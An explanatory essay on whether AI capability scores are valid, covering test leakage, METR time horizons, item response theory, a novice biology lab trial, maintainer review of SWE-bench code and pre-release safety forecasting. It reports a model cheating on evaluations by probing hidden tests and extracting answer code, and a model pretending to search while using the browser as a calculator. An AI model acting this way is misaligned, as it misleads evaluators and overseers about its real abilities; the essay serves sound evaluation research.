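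To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. The results show that the models had seen some of the material in training, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

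An auditor can estimate how much leaked answers raised a score by using a second version of the test with new questions of equal difficulty, which psychologists call a parallel form. If the new questions are harder, scores will fall even without a leak. The first frontier models tested on SWE-bench Pro passed only 23.3% of its tasks, while the best models were scoring 75% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Pro has longer and more difficult tasks, so the drop is poor evidence of how much leaked answers had helped.

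A model that finished training before the old questions became public can help show how much of a newer model's score drop comes from harder new questions and how much from having seen the old ones. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, which suggests that the new ones are 5 points harder. If the newer model scores 80% and 65%, about 10 points of its 15-point drop may come from having seen the old questions. With 500 questions in each version, the standard error of that estimate is about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This estimate assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models.

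Private questions reduce the risk of leaks. ARC Prize scored Astra on what it calls a semi-private set. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, evaluators have to send the questions there. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tests and having developers filter their training data for marker strings that identify test material. It also uses GDPval, a test whose tasks experts write privately.

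In one respect, leaked questions do more damage in AI testing than in hiring. A question in a model's training data can help every copy of that model, while job applicants usually have to find or share the answers themselves. However, an AI auditor who knows when a model's training data end can write new questions after that date and block web searches during the test. The auditor can then be more certain of what the model has seen than an employer can be about an applicant.

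How leaked test questions affect a release decision depends on what the test is for. A leak raises the score, so it can make a coding assistant look better than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, an inflated score leads to unnecessary safeguards. A developer might also dismiss a worryingly high score as the result of a leak, so it needs fresh questions like those OpenAI built for Astra from recently disclosed security flaws.

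### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a right answer that a model got by breaking the rules. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

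| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

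A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing one honestly and cheating on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% (three of four) if the evaluator discards those attempts. Without cheating, the model might have solved none, some or all of those six tasks, so its honest success rate on the ten could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

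When a testing company catches an applicant copying answers, it may cancel the session and offer another with different questions. Cancelling treats the applicant's ability as unknown, as METR's second rule does. This works best if cheating has little to do with which questions an applicant can answer. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, so scoring only the remaining tasks would make it look too capable. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make it look less capable than it is.

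The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the same task again in a new session, which evaluators can arrange more easily for a model than for a person. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also influences how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. But neither remedy deals with cheating that evaluators fail to detect.

The right scoring rule also depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant should count cheating as failure, because it wants working software. An evaluator who fears that a model could break into computer systems should treat a successful attack on the test environment as evidence of that ability. Evaluators should choose the main rule before they see the results, and report how much the alternatives would change the score.

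METR still had to judge whether Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and concluded that it had not, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement may well be right, but it is less independent than a measurement by METR would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response.

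### Inferring an ability from test results

Even a test with sound, secret questions and no cheating may measure something other than what its name suggests. Researchers therefore use latent-ability models, which infer an ability they can't observe directly from patterns in the results. One family, item response theory, gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. In its simplest form,

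chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. If a second model scores 73% on questions of difficulty 2, its ability is 3. This is the same accuracy the first model would be expected to have at difficulty 0, but on harder questions.

Factor models apply a similar idea to whole tests. Suppose many AI models take two maths tests and two history tests, and a single general ability explains why some models do better than others. If each test correlates with that ability at 0.8, any two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Now suppose the two maths tests correlate at 0.85, as do the two history tests, while each maths test correlates with each history test at 0.64. One ability can't produce that pattern, so the results would support separate maths and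 history abilities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. A language model's size, meaning its number of parameters (adjustable internal values), accounted on its own for about 47% of the variation in that factor. An evaluator could easily label such a factor "reasoning ability" when much of it reflects size.

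Kearns proposed a factor model that treats size as a cause of ability and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The model produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. Kearns attributes the improvement partly to how the model handles size. But a version that kept the curve and left out size gave almost the same result, so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

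The new model also predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had left out. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The difference between the new model and the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The study gives good reason to suspect that general ability factors partly measure size, but only weak evidence that the new factors are better.

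Factor models transfer less well from people to AI than retesting does. Psychologists can sample thousands of people who developed separately, whereas many AI models are variants of each other. Kearns describes one earlier study that used only 29 models, and another that reduced a list of 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. If 100 models are slight variations of five originals, they provide little more evidence about how abilities correlate than the five would. Kearns also doubts that language models form a stable population, because they change quickly and developers may release only those that test well. A factor estimated from last year's models may not describe a new model far more capable than any of them.

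### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizons express AI ability in a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a person. The calculation usually assumes that each doubling of this time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by letting that amount vary.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR's method assumes. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that bends to fit this pattern predicted new results better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AIs with horizons of 2 to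 15 minutes, so using the curve makes little difference for the most capable recent models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially overall.

Their ability estimates, rescaled but not yet converted into human time, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore measure general software ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty would keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks.

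Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a valid time horizon but test only two: whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal increases in time mean the same thing across the range. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe an AI's ability, and that human time is a meaningful and well-measured quantity. The last assumption is significant because experts supplied 29% of the task times, rather than anyone timing people who did the task.

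### Should evaluators state a theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation relies on a theory of what capability is, so evaluators should state theirs. Reporting average accuracy treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory gives more credit for success on harder questions. Other theories divide capability into skills and specify which skills each question requires.

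They showed how much this choice can matter by testing seven open models on eight tasks, one of which asked for film recommendations. When a theory linked that task mainly to social reasoning, poor results lowered the models' social reasoning scores. The same answers produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning under a theory that added world knowledge as a separate skill. Publishing only the skill scores would have hidden the assumption behind them.

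Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" explaining what a higher score means, how the questions relate to skills, which conditions the evaluators varied or kept fixed, and whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion. The card would list the harness for an ARC-AGI-3 score and the rule on cheating for a time horizon.

One objection, reasonable for a developer's daily work, is that developers mainly use these tests to check whether the latest version of a model has improved, and a simple average is good enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept this use but note that people often reuse the same scores for claims about safety or general progress. The objection is much weaker once a score affects a release.

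Another objection is that a test should predict what happens in use, whether or not anyone can name the ability behind it. Jo and Wilson agree that performance in use may be the final measure of a test, but argue that a stated theory helps people understand what a score predicts. The theory could still be wrong, so a developer that uses questions about laboratory problems to judge how much a model would help a novice also needs to observe novices working with the model.

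## Whether AI capability scores predict what happens in use

Every validity study needs a criterion, an outcome that the score should predict, and watching novices work with a model is one way to get one. An employer can usually find a criterion, such as supervisors' ratings after a year. A developer deciding whether to release a model could use the harm people do with it, the work it completes, or how it behaves once people are using it.

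### Choosing a criterion for a release decision

Danger thresholds concern harm, but harm is a poor criterion for checking them because the worst kinds are very rare. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. If a new model doubled that risk to 0.6%, the chance of a year without such an outbreak would fall only from 99.7% to 99.4%, so a year without one would be almost no evidence about the model's effect. Waiting for enough outbreaks to get a better estimate would be unacceptable.

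As with rejected applicants, the decision also hides part of the outcome, because safeguards prevent some of the harm that the score is meant to predict. Suppose model A scores 80 on a danger test and would help 10 of every 1,000 attackers if it had no safeguards. Because of the score, the developer adds safeguards that reduce this to 0.5 per 1,000. Model B scores 40 and would help 2 per 1,000, and the developer releases it without safeguards. An auditor who compared scores with recorded harm would find four times as much harm from model B, even though the test correctly ranked model A as more dangerous without safeguards.

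Completed work is easier to observe, and experts can judge it. It suits decisions about whether a model is good enough for a job, and also thresholds for feared abilities that are a kind of work, such as AI research. Behaviour after release is the easiest to count, because the developer has records of millions of conversations. But these records mostly cover ordinary use, and a few determined attackers may behave very differently.

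For the most dangerous abilities, researchers can measure outcomes on a safer task that requires similar skills, though these outcomes are still a proxy for the harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI. That group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the software that blocks dangerous exchanges switched off.

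Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at three tasks that model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

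In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily have arisen by chance. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before the results were known. Most forecasters expected both groups to do better than they did, and expected AI to help substantially.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
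| Median forecast, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, people with a record of accurate forecasting | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Written tests had given a very different impression. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher who worked on the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the AI group had access to o3.

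The two results are compatible because the written test measures how well a model answers an expert's questions, while the trial measures what a novice achieves with its help. A novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. A score can therefore accurately measure how well a model answers an expert's questions and still poorly predict how much the model helps a novice. It might predict better for trained biologists, but this trial did not include them.

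### What the wide interval leaves open

So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

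Hong and colleagues therefore combined evidence from all five tasks in the study, which also included using a pipette and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

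Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI seems to have helped people get started and move through the early steps, although few in either group finished the sequence.

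The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about real attackers. They might do better than the participants if they had more time or more practice with AI, or worse without the trial's fully equipped laboratory and its simplified versions of some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

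The trial is also weak evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer than the ones it tested. A developer can't fix this by checking a new model's score on the written tests, because the trial did not establish how those scores relate to success in the laboratory. The developer would need another trial. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their first forecasts were so far off that these figures can't replace another trial.

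### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In software, the work itself can serve as the criterion. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test described in the previous section, counts an AI's change to a program as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, the maintainer responsible for the code decides whether to merge a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards.

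METR recruited four maintainers from three of the test's 12 projects and asked them to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, although other reviewers had once accepted all of them. Their decisions were an unreliable criterion, as supervisors' ratings are. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards,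 while others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to wrongly reject a good AI change as a good human one. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this for 27 problems and found one exception, but OpenAI's later audit found many tests that reject correct work, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Each model had only one attempt, whereas people can revise their work after a review. METR attributes the gap partly to this and doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

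A test score can be useful even if it is higher than the share of changes that maintainers accept. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing changes, the score would still rank the models correctly, and a company could halve it to estimate acceptance. The ranking can be wrong only if maintainers accept a different share of passing changes from different models. METR found that acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

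### AI agents on unpublished research questions

Release decisions also depend on whether a model can do AI research. Most tests of this ask an agent to improve a number, such as the speed of training a small model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to a research job, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors could judge the results in detail.

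For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for experiments on rented computers. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one fault in the software around the model, but the agents did all the research engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

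The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small experiments that could not have shown whether they worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their claims rather than rethinking the approach.

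A test that scores only engineering is what job performance researchers would call a deficient measure of research, because it leaves out the judgement needed to choose a question and abandon a bad approach. It is also hard to guess which part of research the agents will fail at. Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

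Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. If agents succeeded at half of all such projects, they would fail at two out of two a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues had no human work to compare the papers with, such as papers by researchers who had only six days, whereas METR had 47 human changes. The details of the failures are therefore more informative than the count, especially since another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Developers have since released stronger models, so the study doesn't show what the best current agents can do.

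### Forecasts checked against live use

The most direct comparison of pre-release measurements with live behaviour is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in use, then applied the same checks to real conversations with it after its release.

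The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its live results, although they had revised the method after the model's release. They also made forecasts for two earlier models in hindsight. Across all 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

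This correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and any sensible forecast will get that order roughly right. Suppose three kinds occur in 1, 10 and 100 of every 100,000 replies, and all three rates triple in the new model. A forecast of no change would be too low by a factor of three for each kind, but its correlation with the new rates would still be 1.

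Williams and colleagues made that comparison themselves. For GPT-5.4, their method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But where rates had changed by at least half, it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. For changes of that size, it also predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases that both it and OpenAI's usual tests could cover. The usual tests, which reuse conversations that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7.

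The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, and the researchers estimate that a perfect simulation would have left no error above a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation and the live service used different software to generate replies, a problem they have since addressed. So the software around a model affects forecasts as well as test scores.

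Realistic simulated conversations also make a model less likely to change its behaviour because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test sessions as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated ones.

The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. The simulated conversations also come from users of an older model, so they don't show what people will ask of a model that can do new things. The same AI grader checked the replies before and after release, so any misbehaviour it can't recognise is missing from both figures.

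Outsiders would find the method hard to repeat because, as OpenAI observes, developers usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outside auditor could use the public collection for a rough check, but not to verify a developer's exact figures.

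### Why ten models are too few

A conventional validity study would take many models, correlate their scores with an outcome and use the result to judge the next model. The small number of models is the first obstacle. Suppose an auditor has ten models and finds a correlation of r = 0.60 between a coding score and the share of work that maintainers accept. To get a confidence interval, the auditor converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

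z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here z is ½ ln 4, or 0.69. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.38 for ten models, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.05 to 1.43. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The score might not predict performance in use at all, or it might be a better predictor than any hiring test. With 100 models, the interval for the correlation would run from 0.46 to 0.71.

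Even that calculation assumes the models are independent, but many are variants of each other. Ten models from two families might provide little more than two data points, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. Models from different companies can also resemble each other. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six AI systems on capabilities such as memory and social understanding, and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families.

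The result is harder to interpret because newer models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes nearly any test appear to predict nearly any outcome. A coding score may correlate with accepted work only because both reflect general ability, like the maths and history tests in the previous section. In that case, a history test that tracked general ability equally well would predict accepted work just as well. The auditor should check whether the coding score predicts accepted work better than a measure of general ability does, or compare models released at about the same time.

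AI models can also change before a study of their use is finished. An employer can wait a year for performance ratings because the person it hired will still be much the same. METR reports that developers launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week, so the trial did not test a fixed set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using fixed versions and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the time the researchers publish.

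Safeguards also change. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by switching some of them off, which is the right choice for measuring what a model could do. But their result doesn't estimate how much the released product would help users, who face those safeguards. An auditor who wants to know both should run the trial with and without them.

### Substitutes for a large validity study

Randomised trials avoid the shortage of models because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. A trial can therefore estimate how much one model helps without assuming anything about how scores relate to outcomes in general. METR's post proposes running trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests for each release. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to building some leading biology tests, and took four people more than a year to set up. The proposal works only if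 the developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model.

Before a trial, researchers should also record what they would conclude from each result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they took a fivefold gain in the laboratory to mean only about twice the risk. Others may disagree with that estimate, but if a developer writes down a figure in advance, it can't decide afterwards that an inconvenient result doesn't matter.

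A staged release can provide a criterion for behaviour. Suppose a developer forecasts 2 harmful replies per 100,000 and commits to pausing if the rate exceeds 10. It first gives the model to a small share of users and checks 300,000 replies. It should find about 6 harmful replies if the forecast is right and about 30 if the rate is 10 per 100,000, so chance is unlikely to hide the difference. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per 100,000. The developer should choose the first users at random where possible, because trusted testers may ask for different things than the public does. It should also compare its forecasts with the assumption of no change, as Williams and colleagues did.

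For useful work, experts can review a random sample. If the call centre tried out an AI agent, supervisors could rate unlabelled transcripts of 100 AI calls mixed with 100 human calls. The ratings of the human calls would show how strict the supervisors are. A sample of 100 calls would give the share that were satisfactory to within about 10 percentage points. Prunty and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind even after carefully comparing a system's capabilities with the job. They liken their scores to an aptitude assessment, which can produce a shortlist but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period.

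The auditor can also test whether the same score predicts the same performance in use for different model families, much as a test for differential prediction compares groups of job applicants. METR's maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. If a company set one cut score on the automated tests for every model, it could accept a GPT model whose code its engineers would reject more often than code from an Anthropic model with the same score.

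Such a comparison requires many pieces of work but not many models. Suppose maintainers would accept 50% of one family's code changes that pass the tests and 35% of another's. The auditor would need about 170 such changes from each family to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and models can produce that many quickly. But if all of a family's changes come from one model, the relation found between its score and accepted work may not hold for its successor. The auditor should therefore sample several versions in each family and repeat the review when a new one comes out.
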